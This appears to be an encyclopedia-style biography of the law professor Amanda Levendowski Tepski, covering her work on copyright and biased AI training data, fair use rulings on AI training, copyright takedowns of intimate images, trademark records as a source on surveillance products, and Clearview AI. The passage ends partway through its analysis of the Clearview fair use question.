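# Amanda Levendowski Tepski: career, clinic and scholarship on copyright, surveillance and AI

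## From NYU to Georgetown: education, law practice and first teaching post

Amanda Levendowski Tepski is a legal scholar in Washington, D.C., who works on copyright, privacy and technology. They are a Professor of Law at Georgetown Law (Associate Professor in older biographies) and founding director of its Intellectual Property and Information Policy (iPIP) Clinic, a course in which students do legal work for real clients under faculty supervision. Levendowski Tepski published as Amanda Levendowski until 2025, when law reviews printed one article under each name.

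Levendowski argues that copyright law pushes AI developers towards biased data, that copyright and trademark law can be used against surveillance, and that lawyers should weigh the harms of the technologies they advise on. Levendowski's interest in copyright began with music.

### A two-second guitar sample

As an undergraduate at New York University (NYU), Levendowski interned at independent publishing houses and loved mash-ups, which layer parts of one song over another. Law became the obvious next step when they came across Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films, a 2005 appeals court decision about sampling, the copying of a snippet from an existing recording into a new one. In an interview for Georgetown Law's *New Faculty* (2019), Levendowski remembered wondering, "Are all my favorite songs illicit?" At NYU they designed their own course of study in publishing, copyright and technology,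 and graduated summa cum laude. They were also a national champion in college mock trial in 2010.

The case is a good introduction to the law on which most of Levendowski's later work is based. "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", by George Clinton and the Funkadelics, opens with a four-second, three-note riff on an unaccompanied electric guitar. The rap song "100 Miles and Runnin'" uses a two-second copy of the riff, lowered in pitch and looped, in five places. The song later appeared on a film soundtrack, and Westbound Records, which claimed the rights in the Funkadelic recording, sued the film company. The suit was one of 476 that a judge had created by splitting up a single complaint against about 800 defendants.

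Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights once the work is fixed in some form. Only the owner may copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, or perform or display it in public, or allow someone else to do so. Copyright protects the author's expression, not the underlying ideas. Recorded music carries two separate copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recorded sounds, and Westbound's claim concerned the sounds. Another band may record its own performance of the same riff without infringing the copyright in the first recording, though it would still need permission from whoever owns the composition.

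The trial judge threw out Westbound's claim because the copying was too slight to matter, or *de minimis* in legal terms. The judge found that no reasonable juror, even one who knew Clinton's music, would recognise the riff in the rap song without a hint. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed. Under the Copyright Act, the owner of a recording has no claim against a new recording that consists "entirely" of independently made sounds. Judge Ralph Guy inferred that the owner's rights do cover a recording that contains any of the original sounds, however few. "Get a license or do not sample," he wrote. He reasoned that nobody samples by accident, and that the rule would not stifle creativity much because a musician could always replay the riff, at a cost that would cap the price of a licence.

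The inference from "entirely" is shaky, because the rule that wholly re-recorded sounds never infringe does not settle whether a trivial snippet of the original does. Charles Cronin, who reprints the opinion with a commentary, called the court's position "startlingly bold" and found little support for it in the statute's history. He also drew on a *Harvard Law Review* note, which pointed out that in rap the new work often does not exist apart from the sounds that went into it, so replaying them is a poor substitute for sampling.

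In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit refused to follow the rule. The case concerned a 0.23-second horn chord in Madonna's "Vogue", and two of the three judges held that trivial copying of a recording, like trivial copying of any other work, is not infringement. The conflict between the two appeals courts was still unresolved in 2026, according to Musicologize's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*, so a musician who samples a recording in Nashville faces a stricter rule than one in Los Angeles.

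Guy left the film company one possible defense, fair use, which the trial judge remained free to consider. Fair use is the US rule that some copying of protected works without permission is lawful. Unlike the *de minimis* rule, it can cover substantial or even complete copying if there is good enough reason for it. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to weigh.

The first is the purpose and character of the copying. Commercial use tends to count against the copier, while transformative use, which gives the material a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original, counts in the copier's favour. The second is the nature of the original, since factual works get less protection than imaginative ones. The third is how much the copier took and whether it was the heart of the work. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, including the market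 for licences.

For "100 Miles and Runnin'", the fair use factors would have favoured different sides. The song was a commercial product and the riff was creative music, both of which help Westbound. But two seconds is very little, the rappers had made something quite different with it, and hardly anyone would buy the rap song in place of the Funkadelic one. Westbound could still point to lost licence fees, since many artists do pay to sample. The Sixth Circuit did not say how the fair use question should be decided. Courts weigh the factors together, case by case, and may consider others outside the list, such as how the copying benefits the public. This makes fair use flexible but hard to rely on in advance, so a cautious person will copy whatever carries the least legal risk. *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), Levendowski's best-developed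 early article, raises the same concern about AI developers.

### Law school and Wikipedia

Levendowski stayed at NYU for law school and graduated in 2014 with the Walter J. Derenberg Prize for copyright law. They were editor-in-chief of the moot court board and spent summers at two law firms, Davis Wright Tremaine and Cooley. In their final year they took the school's Technology Law and Policy Clinic, which, they said in NYU Law's *Amanda Levendowski ’14*, "changed what kind of lawyer I want to be".

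By then Levendowski had been editing Wikipedia for several years. According to Wiki Education's *From student to professor* (2020), they started around 2010, when a college professor in the pilot of what became the Wikipedia Student Program had the class improve articles. Levendowski worked on the one about the FAIR USE Act, a failed copyright reform bill. In law school, while writing a paper on how copyright could help victims of "revenge porn" (now more often called nonconsensual intimate imagery), they noticed that Wikipedia had no article on the subject and wrote one for credit under Professor Christopher Sprigman. By 2020 it had drawn more than a million views, and Levendowski expected it to have more readers than any of their scholarship.

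In February 2014, the Criminal Court of the City of New York decided *People v Barber* (2014), in which prosecutors accused a man of posting nude photographs of his girlfriend on Twitter and sending them to her employer and sister. It was apparently the first time a New York court had considered criminal charges over such conduct. In the opening footnote, Judge Steven Statsinger remarked that the practice had become common enough to have its own Wikipedia page, and he used that page's definition: sexually explicit media that someone shares publicly online without the consent of the person shown. NYU Law Magazine's *Leading Questions* (2014) credits Levendowski and Sprigman with that definition.

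"It was so new that the court had to go to Wikipedia," Levendowski later told Georgetown. "Had to" is a little strong, and Simple Justice's *Defining Down Revenge Porn* (2014), a post on a legal blog, called the choice of source curious. The definition had no bearing on the result either. Statsinger called the alleged conduct reprehensible and dismissed every charge, because each of the three statutes required something that the prosecutors had not alleged:

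- Aggravated harassment required some communication with the woman herself, and the man had sent the pictures only to other people.
- Dissemination of an unlawful surveillance image required that someone had obtained the picture unlawfully, for instance by secret filming, and that the defendant knew it.
- Public display of offensive sexual material required a public display, which in the judge's view a Twitter post was not, and content that went beyond nudity.

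The case shows how little the criminal law of the time offered a victim. Levendowski proposed copyright as a substitute in a student paper and made the same argument for general readers in *The Atlantic* that month.

Levendowski continued to work on Wikipedia. The year they graduated, they rewrote the article on Barbara Ringer, the lead architect of the Copyright Act of 1976, and they later took on a biography of Ringer as a project. In 2015 they appeared in a *60 Minutes* report on Wikipedia's editors. As a professor, they assigned similar work to students. In 2020, one student worked on the article about Google v. Oracle, a software copyright case then pending before the Supreme Court.

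### Two law firms and the NYU clinic

The years in practice are the least documented part of Levendowski's career. Georgetown University's *Amanda Levendowski* lists work at the New York offices of two large commercial law firms, Cooley and Kirkland & Ellis, but gives no dates. NYU Law describes Cooley as a summer job, so at least some of that work came before graduation. Levendowski was an associate at Kirkland, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, presumably after graduation. It is unclear whether Levendowski returned to Cooley after graduating.

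Levendowski must have spent less than three years in full-time practice, between the middle of 2014 and early 2017. *How Copyright Law Creates Biased Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of the AI article for the We Robot conference of spring 2017, already lists Levendowski's next title, clinical teaching fellow at NYU.

The new job combined co-teaching the clinic that Levendowski had taken as a student with a research fellowship at NYU's Information Law Institute. Jason Schultz founded the clinic in 2012. NYU Law's *NYU Technology Law & Policy Clinic* describes a one-semester course in which about half the students join their teachers and a partner organisation on cases already under way. The others represent individuals and nonprofits, mostly on intellectual property.

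Much of the output consists of amicus briefs, which people or groups outside a lawsuit file to give the court an argument or some expertise that the parties may not supply. The list in NYU Law's *Government Surveillance and Digital Privacy* gives a fair idea of the range in Levendowski's time:

| Date | Client | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Copyright scholars | Capitol Records v. ReDigi: may the buyer of a digital music file resell it, as one can resell a CD? |
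| April 2017 | Wikimedia Foundation and others | Hassell v. Bird, a California case on free expression online |
| May 2017 | 42 intellectual property professors | Oracle v. Google, on copyright in software |
| October 2018 | Tech:NYC, an industry group | Airbnb v. City of New York |
| November 2018 | American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Frontier Foundation | A motion to unseal a court fight over whether Facebook had to give the government technical help |

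NYU groups the list by subject and does not name the lawyers who worked on each brief, so Levendowski's contribution to each matter is unknown. In 2018 the clinic also worked on a certification guide for the Open Source Hardware Association. The association has certified a perfume Levendowski created, called World Wide Web, as its first fragrance.

In the 2018 article, Levendowski discussed two of the NYU clinic's copyright cases, ReDigi and Fox News v. TVEyes, and disclosed the connections. TVEyes concerned a service that kept a searchable archive of television and radio broadcasts. Kirkland represented Fox News, which won on appeal in 2018. Levendowski noted that the clinic had filed an amicus brief in TVEyes before they joined it. They did not say this about the clinic's February 2017 brief in ReDigi, which suggests that they had joined by then. Levendowski did not say whether they had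 worked on TVEyes at Kirkland, but stated that the article drew only on public information. The disclosure is useful because the article argues for a generous view of fair use, and Levendowski had come from a firm that had opposed a fair use defence on a client's behalf.

Georgetown hired Levendowski in 2019 to start its own clinic, and the first six students were due to begin in spring 2020. For its twentieth anniversary in 2021, the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2021) named Levendowski one of twenty future leaders in technology policy. It judged candidates on their promise and their past work on technology policy in the public interest. Georgetown's Gender+ Justice programme gave Levendowski a fellowship for research on face surveillance, and in 2024–25 Levendowski belonged to the research network of Library Futures (Library Futures, *Amanda Levendowski*).

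## Copyright, fair use and biased AI

In 2013 Google released word2vec, a toolkit that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so a computer can use arithmetic to complete analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Warsaw is to Poland". In 2016, researchers at Boston University and Microsoft found that word2vec also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Google had trained it on Google News articles, and it had picked up the stereotypes in them.

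Levendowski opened the 2018 article on AI bias with this example. Other scholars had traced such bias to flawed algorithms, incomplete data and a workforce of mostly white men. Levendowski thought they had missed a legal cause, copyright, and argued in four steps:

1. AI systems learn from copies of human works, many of them under copyright.
2. Copyright makes those works risky to copy, and it hampers people who want to examine AI systems or build better ones.
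3. Developers therefore turn to works that are easy to get and unlikely to bring a lawsuit, even if those works are demonstrably biased.
4. Fair use makes it lawful to copy better works, and so can reduce the bias.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems learn from copies. To recognise cats, a system needs many pictures of cats, and it will learn whatever the pictures have in common. If they all show tortoiseshells, it may mistake a brindled dog for a cat because of its mottled coat. Someone usually owns the copyright in such pictures. In 2018, no court had decided whether a copy made for training counts as a copy in the legal sense. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) reports that the US Copyright Office took the view in 2025 that training does involve copies in that sense.

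### How copyright gets in the way

The most obvious obstacle is the penalty, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, and a training set may hold millions of works. Levendowski also makes the less obvious point that copyright protects existing AI systems from scrutiny and competition.

One way to find bias is reverse engineering, or working out how a closed system functions, often from its inputs and outputs. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), an appeals court held that copying a games company's code for this purpose was fair use. But in 1998 Congress made it unlawful, with a few exceptions, to break a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, but when Levendowski wrote, nobody had asked for one to test AI for bias.

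Journalists face a related risk when they publish what they find. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used public records on more than 11,000 people in Florida to examine COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that COMPAS was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for black defendants as for white ones, though the software's maker disputed the method. ProPublica then published its data. Levendowski asks what would have happened if the biased material had been copyrighted photographs, which ProPublica could not have published without risking a lawsuit. The worry is reasonable but hypothetical, since copyright did not stop the actual investigation.

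Large companies can get training data without much legal risk, but new competitors mostly cannot. Facebook's nearly 2 billion users supplied it with text and photographs under its terms of service. IBM got access to more than 12 million pages of medical literature through a partnership with a cancer hospital. Google licensed news articles after a news agency sued it. Google also released word2vec without the articles it was trained on, so outsiders could see the bias in the finished tool but could not correct it during training.

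### Biased, low-friction data

Newcomers still need data, and Levendowski expects them to train on works that are cheap, easy to get and legally low-risk, despite demonstrable bias. Levendowski coined the term biased, low-friction data (BLFD) for such works.

The Enron emails are the standard example. In 2003 a federal energy regulator posted online 1.6 million emails written by employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that had collapsed in a fraud scandal. An MIT professor bought the raw files for $10,000 and released them in a form computers could read, and developers have trained spam filters and other software on them. Copyright still protects some of the messages, but by 2018 nobody had sued over their use as training data. The emails came from a narrow group at a company known for its unethical culture, and researchers have even used them to study gender bias.

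The Enron emails are better evidence of bias than of copyright's influence. Large collections of real emails are rare mainly because people keep their emails private, and fair use doesn't give anyone access to private emails.

Works in the public domain carry no copyright risk, but in 2018 most published works in the US public domain dated from before 1923, and their authors were wealthier, whiter and more Western than published authors are today. (The cut-off has since moved forward a year every January, and reached 1931 in 2026.) Levendowski's example is the word "queer", which meant "strange" until the Marquess of Queensberry used it as an insult for gay men in 1894. Gay people later reclaimed it. An AI assistant trained only on pre-1923 books would miss the reclaimed sense, and would have no useful answer for a teenager who wondered whether she was queer.

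Few developers would build an assistant that way. Librarians at UC Berkeley make a more realistic version of the point in a post shared by Digital Scholarship. They argue that scholars who could train AI only on public domain works would be limited in the questions they could study, because those works do not represent all of culture.

Wikipedia is current, and its text is free for anyone to reuse because contributors license it that way. But in a 2011 survey, only 8.5% of its editors were women. Levendowski notes another estimate of 16.1%, which is still low. This imbalance affects the articles. When Levendowski wrote, the entry on the American football player Rob Gronkowski was almost 4,000 words long, while Stanleyetta Titus, a suffragist and one of the first women to join the New York state bar, had no entry.

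### The fair use argument

Levendowski's remedy is to let developers copy a wider range of works under fair use. Levendowski goes through each of the four fair use factors to argue that a court should allow this copying.

Levendowski compares the purpose of copying works for AI training with that of Google Books. Google scanned more than 20 million books to build a search engine, and an appeals court found this highly transformative because the scans helped people find books and did not replace reading them. Similarly, training turns a novel into data about how people use language and a selfie into data about faces. Levendowski adds that copying works to reduce bias can be a way of criticizing human prejudice. This argument is strained, because the copying itself communicates nothing to anyone.

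The fair use factor concerning the nature of the original work could count against developers, because it gives creative works extra protection. Levendowski answers with a case about Turnitin, which stores students' essays to detect plagiarism. The court held that using a creative work for a purpose unrelated to its creativity need not count against the copier. Michael Carroll, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2019, thought this reasoning gave the transformative purpose "a second bite at the apple". In his view, the factor should measure how much original expression the work contains, regardless of the copier's purpose.

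On the amount copied, courts have accepted the copying of whole works when the purpose requires it, especially if the public never sees the full copies. Google Books, which showed readers only snippets, won its fair use case, while TVEyes, a broadcast archive that let subscribers watch clips of up to ten minutes, lost.

Levendowski admits that a company strengthens its fair use defence by keeping its training data secret, but that outsiders cannot check the data for bias without seeing some of it. Levendowski replies that a person who publishes training data to expose bias is not offering the works for others to enjoy. Carroll asked how much of the data such a person could lawfully publish, but the article does not specify an amount.

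Levendowski argues that training AI on copyrighted works does not replace them in the market, since people do not pass over a novel because a computer has processed it. Copyright owners might still claim lost licence fees, because some companies pay for training data. Levendowski answers that courts should count lost fees only when the new use substitutes for the old one, and that requiring licences would further favour companies such as Google.

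Carroll, who disclosed that he was making a related argument, found the overall analysis persuasive but "a little thin". He also mentioned, but disagreed with, an objection that would matter later. Benjamin Sobel had argued in 2017 that the market factor should weigh against developers who train systems on creative works to generate competing ones.

### Does more data mean less bias?

Even if fair use covers training, the argument also depends on the extra works making AI less biased. Levendowski expects this because the works would dilute the biased, low-friction data (BLFD), developers could choose works that fill known gaps, and larger datasets make systems more accurate. The study Levendowski cites for the last point measured overall accuracy in image recognition. Overall accuracy can rise while a system still treats some groups worse than others.

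Dilution works only if the new material is less biased than the old. Suppose a dataset mentions 1,000 programmers, 800 of them men. Adding 1,000 mentions in the same proportion leaves the share of men at 80%, while adding 1,000 split evenly between men and women lowers it to 65%.

The machine learning research group Fast Forward Labs raised this problem in *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response to Levendowski's proposal that predated her final article. The group found her legal analysis persuasive and the benefits real but overstated, since recent textbooks, for example, might be no less biased than Wikipedia.

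Levendowski concedes that copyrighted works are biased too. The stereotypes in word2vec, for example, came from copyrighted journalism, the kind of material that fair use would make available to others. Levendowski also notes that the first AI assistants could not answer basic questions about menstruation or sexual assault, even though their developers had access to modern data.

The argument is stronger for bias caused by gaps in the training data than for bias caused by prejudice in it. A system trained only on pictures of tortoiseshells needs pictures of other cats, and one trained only on pre-1923 books needs newer books. Almost any broader collection will help. But when most of what people write contains a stereotype, someone has to deliberately choose or reweight the material, and fair use permits this but does not require it. Copyright law might remove one obstacle to less biased AI,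 which is less than the "fix" in the article's title.

### The courts and the Copyright Office in 2025 and 2026

Levendowski expected courts to face these questions soon. By spring 2026 there were nearly a hundred active US copyright suits against makers of generative AI, according to Bruni. Three early rulings dealt with fair use in training:

| Case | What the company copied | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
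| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (February 2025) | Summaries of legal points from the Westlaw database, to build a rival research tool | Not fair use, particularly because the tool competed with Westlaw |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (June 2025) | Books, both purchased and pirated, to train language models | Fair use for training on lawfully acquired books, but not for pirated copies |
| Kadrey v. Meta (June 2025) | Books, including pirated ones, to train language models | Fair use, since the authors had too little evidence of market harm |

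All three rulings came from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them. The Third Circuit agreed to hear an early appeal in Ross. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, one of the largest copyright settlements in US history.

The two book cases support Levendowski's view that training has a new purpose. In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that Meta copied the books to train "innovative tools" that can perform many tasks. The legal scholar Edward Lee (2025) quoted this passage to the Senate.

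The market factor has proved harder for developers than the 2018 article suggested. Levendowski wrote mostly about systems that search, classify or answer questions, while the new models can produce whole books. Chhabria took seriously the theory of market dilution, under which large numbers of AI-written books could reduce sales of human-written ones without copying any of them. He suggested that authors with better evidence might win on it. The Copyright Office raised the same concern in its 2025 report on training. Judge William Alsup rejected the theory in Bartz, and compared the authors' complaint to a worry that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create competing works. Chhabria called that comparison "inapt". The theory is close to Sobel's 2017 objection and remains disputed.

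In Ross, a newcomer tried to compete with an established company by training on its material, and copyright stopped it. The case fits the problem Levendowski describes, but fair use, her proposed remedy, did not help the newcomer.

Levendowski's prediction about BLFD has held up poorly for the largest developers. Anthropic and Meta took the legal risk of copying modern books in bulk rather than relying only on old books and Wikipedia. Levendowski partly foresaw this. She thought dominant companies were probably already copying without permission, since they could best afford a lawsuit. Smaller developers are still in a weak position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Generative AI, Copyright Infringement, and Fair Use* (2025) argues that legal uncertainty raises the cost of capital, protects incumbents and keeps out new entrants.

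Secrecy about training data has also persisted. Techstrong, a publisher with a stake in the dispute, complains in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (2026) that OpenAI describes its training sources only in broad categories. Publishers therefore cannot tell whether a model learned from their articles, and researchers cannot check the data for bias. Copyright is probably only one reason for the secrecy, because companies also want to keep useful information from their rivals.

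Bias seems to have played no part in the rulings. In Bruni's account, Bartz largely bypassed the question of wider public benefit, and Kadrey addressed it only briefly. The Copyright Office's report, however, recorded a concern among commenters that is essentially Levendowski's argument: compulsory licensing could force researchers to rely on narrower, less representative datasets.

### Public benefits and public harms

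In 2025 Levendowski returned to fair use in the Cardozo Law Review with a more critical article about public benefit, which courts have considered since a 1966 case about a biography. Levendowski counted 38 decisions up to 2023 that invoked public benefit, half of them about novel technologies, according to Bruni, with whom Levendowski shared a chart of the cases. In the key technology cases, Levendowski found that courts had treated five values as benefits: expression, knowledge, entertainment, competition and efficiency. In Sega v. Accolade, for example, the court valued competition between video game makers.

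The most important of these cases is Google v. Oracle (2021). Google had copied some of the Java programming language's code so that programmers could use familiar commands when writing Android software. The Supreme Court found this fair and told courts to consider the public benefits that copying is likely to produce. Levendowski concludes that judges can no longer avoid considering those benefits. That reading looks too strong so far, given how little the judges in Bartz and Kadrey wrote about them. Bruni understands the Court to have asked judges to consider public benefit only where appropriate, which allows them to leave it out in some cases.

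Levendowski mainly objects that courts count a technology's benefits but not its harms. Levendowski argues that in the mid-2000s, judges excused algorithms that invaded privacy, coerced people or produced biased results because they were efficient. With AI, the overlooked harms could also include misinformation and environmental damage.

Others would weigh the benefits and harms differently. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) agrees that courts should not look at benefits alone, but it focuses on harms to authors and to sources such as Wikipedia. Lee, in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025), wants technological progress to count as much as creative progress. He also doubts that courts can competently weigh such different goods against each other, as Bruni notes.

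Levendowski has little faith in courts here either. By the time a case reaches a judge, the harm has happened, and courts prioritize compensation over prevention. Congress could define public benefit but would probably not agree on a definition. Levendowski therefore turns to lawyers, who can advise clients before they build anything and who, in Levendowski's view, have a duty to understand the technology and how it affects people. The proposed method, FAIRR, borrows from threat modelling, in which computer scientists list the ways a system could go wrong so that they can prevent them.

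Take an invented client, a start-up that wants to copy 100,000 hours of podcasts to train software that writes up doctors' appointments. Its lawyer would go through five steps:

1. Formalize the purpose. The start-up writes down exactly what the software is for: turning speech in a clinic into notes, and not, say, imitating the podcasters' voices.
2. Assess the benefits. Doctors would spend less time typing, patients would get fuller records, and the dominant supplier would have a rival.
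3. Identify the harms. If most podcasters have similar accents, the software may misunderstand other patients, and a wrong dose in the notes could injure someone. The podcasts may also contain private details about guests.
4. Reconsider the benefits in light of the harms. The software saves little time if doctors must correct some patients' notes line by line. The start-up could license recordings of missing accents, test the error rate for each group and delete the audio after training.
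5. Report to the client. The lawyer explains that the fair use argument is decent, because nobody will read clinical notes in place of listening to a podcast, but that pirated recordings would endanger it. The report also covers how the public might react and whether the product would do more good than harm.

The client then decides whether to follow the advice. A court could well find the copying fair even if the start-up never tested any accents. The five steps also don't settle how much harm is too much, so two careful lawyers could reach opposite conclusions.

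FAIRR follows from a change in Levendowski's view of fair use. In 2018 they concluded that the values behind fair use align with the goal of reducing bias, and approvingly cited the Turnitin court's finding of a "substantial public benefit". Under the 2025 standard, that finding is incomplete without asking what the students lost. In *Feminist Cyberlaw Series*, Levendowski says outright that fair use can further sexist, racist and colonialist uses.

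The 2018 article hinted at this. It ended by distinguishing what is legal from what is ethical, and it mentioned scholars who would rather restrict some AI systems than make them less biased. Levendowski still argues that copyright matters to biased AI, and the topic remains one of the case studies in the workshop described in *Feminist Cyberlaw Futures*. But they no longer treat wider access to data as good in itself, and they now give more weight to each system's purpose. *IP x Social Justice Quintet* argues that fair use may permit many kinds of machine learning and still not cover face surveillance.

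## Copyright and trademark law as tools against surveillance and image abuse

Copyright exists to encourage people to create works, and trademark law helps customers tell one seller from another. Levendowski has put both to other uses: getting intimate pictures off websites, finding out what surveillance companies are building, and stopping companies from copying photographs of people's faces. In each case, Levendowski applies an existing rule to a harm that privacy law handles badly.

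Copyright has practical advantages over waiting for a privacy law, which Congress may take years to pass. It already applies nationwide, individuals can enforce it themselves, and courts can award large sums. Even so, Levendowski writes in *Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law* (2022) that the article "should not need to exist", and blames decades of lobbying for a Congress that cares more about copyright than about privacy.

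### Taking down intimate pictures

In the early 2010s, Hunter Moore ran IsAnyoneUp, a website that published sexual pictures submitted by anyone, often with the full name and social media accounts of the person shown. It drew more than 500 million page views and earned Moore over $13,000 a month. Victims could do little about the site itself because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A victim could sue the ex-partner who uploaded a picture, but winning would not remove the copies on other sites.

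Section 230 does not protect websites from copyright claims, and Levendowski's student paper *Using Copyright to Combat Revenge Porn* (2014) relies on that exception. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. In a survey of 864 victims, more than 80% of the pictures were selfies, so most victims owned the copyright in them.

Moore's claim that people who send someone a nude selfie give up ownership of it, as with any gift, confuses a copy with the copyright. Someone who receives a letter owns that copy but may not publish the text, and the same is true of a picture. Levendowski conceded to NYU Law Magazine that using copyright this way seems counterintuitive, because people associate copyright with encouraging artists. But her paper does find an incentive, since people would not share such pictures unless they believed they could control who saw them.

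The main tool is the takedown notice, which Congress created in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A website avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner reports. The process works like this:

1. The victim collects the address of every page that shows the picture and finds the site's contact for copyright complaints.
2. The victim sends a notice with a name, signature and contact details, identifies the picture, links to it, and states that the use is unauthorised.
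3. The site removes the picture. If it ignores the notice, it loses its legal protection and the victim can sue it.
4. The person who posted the picture may send a counter-notice. The site can then restore the picture after about two weeks unless the victim sues.
5. The victim can also ask search engines to remove their links to the picture.

None of this requires a lawyer or a registered copyright. Commercial porn sites often comply quickly because they deal with piracy complaints all the time.

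The method fails when someone else took the picture, because that person owns the copyright, whether they are an ex-partner or a stranger who filmed in secret. Victims must also register the copyright before they can sue, and they can claim statutory damages only for infringement that starts after registration. Hardly anyone registers a selfie in advance, and registering one means sending the Copyright Office a copy of the picture the victim wants to hide.

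Another problem is reposting, which Levendowski compares to Whac-a-Mole. A hostile site may respond to a takedown notice by publicising the victim's request or urging users to spread the picture, and a site abroad may ignore the notice. One site referred victims to a "takedown lawyer" who charged $250 and may have been the site's manager using a false name. Copyright therefore works best against sites whose operators want to obey the law. Copyright claims can also succeed in court. In 2018, one victim won $450,000 for copyright infringement as part of a $6.4 million judgment.

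Congress has since addressed the problem directly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime, with some exceptions, to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to run a removal process:

| | Copyright takedown notice | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The copyright owner, usually the photographer | The person shown, whoever took or generated the picture |
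| Deadline for removal | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| Other copies on the site | The owner normally has to report each one | The platform must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| If the site refuses | The owner can sue | The Federal Trade Commission can act, but the victim cannot sue under the Act |
| If the poster objects | Counter-notice | No set procedure |

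The 2025 Act fills the largest gap in Levendowski's proposal because it protects victims whether or not they took the picture themselves. It also covers fake pictures, in which the victim usually owns no copyright. Since 2022, a separate federal law has let victims sue the person who shared a picture. Copyright is still useful against search engines, which the Act probably does not cover, and for victims who want to sue a website themselves. Levendowski proposed it as the main remedy in 2014, but it is now more of a backup.

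### Searching trademark filings

Trademark law helps people find out about surveillance products, which they often learn of only after the police have started using them. Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets hide many products, and public records requests are slow. Patents are public, but a company can patent something it never intends to make. *Trademarks as Surveillance Transparency* (2021) recommends searching the federal trademark register, which is free. Applicants must be using the name in business or genuinely intend to, and they risk losing their protection if they misrepresent the facts.

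Levendowski points to three useful parts of a trademark application. One shows whether the name is already in use and, if so, since when. Another describes the goods or services in plain language and sorts them into numbered classes. The third is the specimen, a picture of the name in use, such as a label or a screenshot. The specimen for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, included a map that named more than 50 cities using the system.

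To look for new products, a researcher can search for "surveillance" in the description of goods and limit the results to class 9, which covers hardware and software. Class 42 covers computer services and class 45 covers security services. The researcher then uses the application's serial number to open the documents. In 2023, the government replaced the search system that Levendowski describes, but the same kind of search still works.

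A search of this kind turned up a trademark application for AMAZON RING. Amazon had bought Ring, which makes video doorbells, in February 2018. That October, Levendowski reported in a blog post, *How can we learn about the AI systems*, that the application covered "electronic surveillance devices that can be deployed to gather evidence or intelligence". The post dates the application to 13 September 2018, but a draft of the later essay says 13 August. In July 2019, journalists revealed that Ring had made secret agreements with police departments to promote its doorbells.

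The essay's claim that the filing had publicly revealed Amazon's vision for Ring is partly hindsight. In the 2018 post, Levendowski wrote that it "isn't entirely clear what Amazon envisions", and the phrase about evidence was one item in a list of dozens. The description did not mention police partnerships, which journalists found through public records requests. The filing was a good reason to investigate Amazon's plans, but it was not enough to establish what they were.

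Companies can also conceal much from people who search trademark records. A company called A9.com filed the AMAZON RING application and transferred it to Amazon only in May 2019, so a search for Amazon as the owner before then would have missed it. Some companies file first in a country such as Trinidad and Tobago, whose register is not open to the public, and claim that earlier date in the United States months later. A company that has not yet used a name does not have to supply a specimen, and no company has to register a trademark. Even in a complete filing, a company does not have to disclose who bought the product or how often it makes mistakes.

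In 2023 Levendowski added an essay on the names themselves, such as PALANTIR. The data analysis company Palantir took its name from the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, which the villain uses to spy on and deceive people. Such a name is some evidence of how the founders saw their product, but it is weaker evidence than a description of goods, because a surveillance product can have a harmless name like "Ring" and plenty of companies choose sinister names for harmless products.

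### Are scraped profile pictures fair use?

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on his front lawn and held him for thirty hours because face recognition software had matched him to a blurry surveillance photograph of someone else. The same month, the *New York Times* revealed that the start-up Clearview AI had copied three billion photographs from Facebook, LinkedIn, Venmo and other sites. About 600 police departments were using its software to identify people.

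Levendowski wants a federal ban on police use of face recognition, and offers copyright as a stopgap. The alternatives in 2022 were all incomplete. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped selling the technology to police, but smaller suppliers had not. San Francisco had banned its police from using face recognition, but they still relied on a match from another agency. Facebook paid $650 million under Illinois's strong biometric privacy law, but the law protected only people in Illinois.

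Clearview made copies when it collected the photographs and more copies when it showed them to customers. When the journalist Thomas Smith requested his file with a picture of himself making latkes, he got back nine other pictures of himself. Levendowski's case therefore depends on fair use, and the article goes through its four factors.

On purpose, Levendowski argues that people post profile pictures to show who they are, and that Clearview copies them to establish who people are. Clearview calls itself a search engine, and courts have found image search engines to be fair use. But those were open to everyone and helped people find the original pages. Levendowski thinks Clearview is more like the paid services that lost in court: TVEyes and Meltwater, which copied news articles. (Levendowski had been a summer associate at Davis Wright Tremaine, which won the Meltwater case, and says so.)

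The article still concludes that this factor "tilts slightly" towards the companies, because courts had called even TVEyes somewhat transformative. That may now be too generous to them, because the Supreme Court held in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023) that this factor will probably weigh against commercial copying for much the same purpose as the original, unless there is some other justification. The parties would then dispute how broadly to describe the purpose. Both uses could be described as "identifying someone", but introducing yourself to friends is quite different from helping police identify a stranger.

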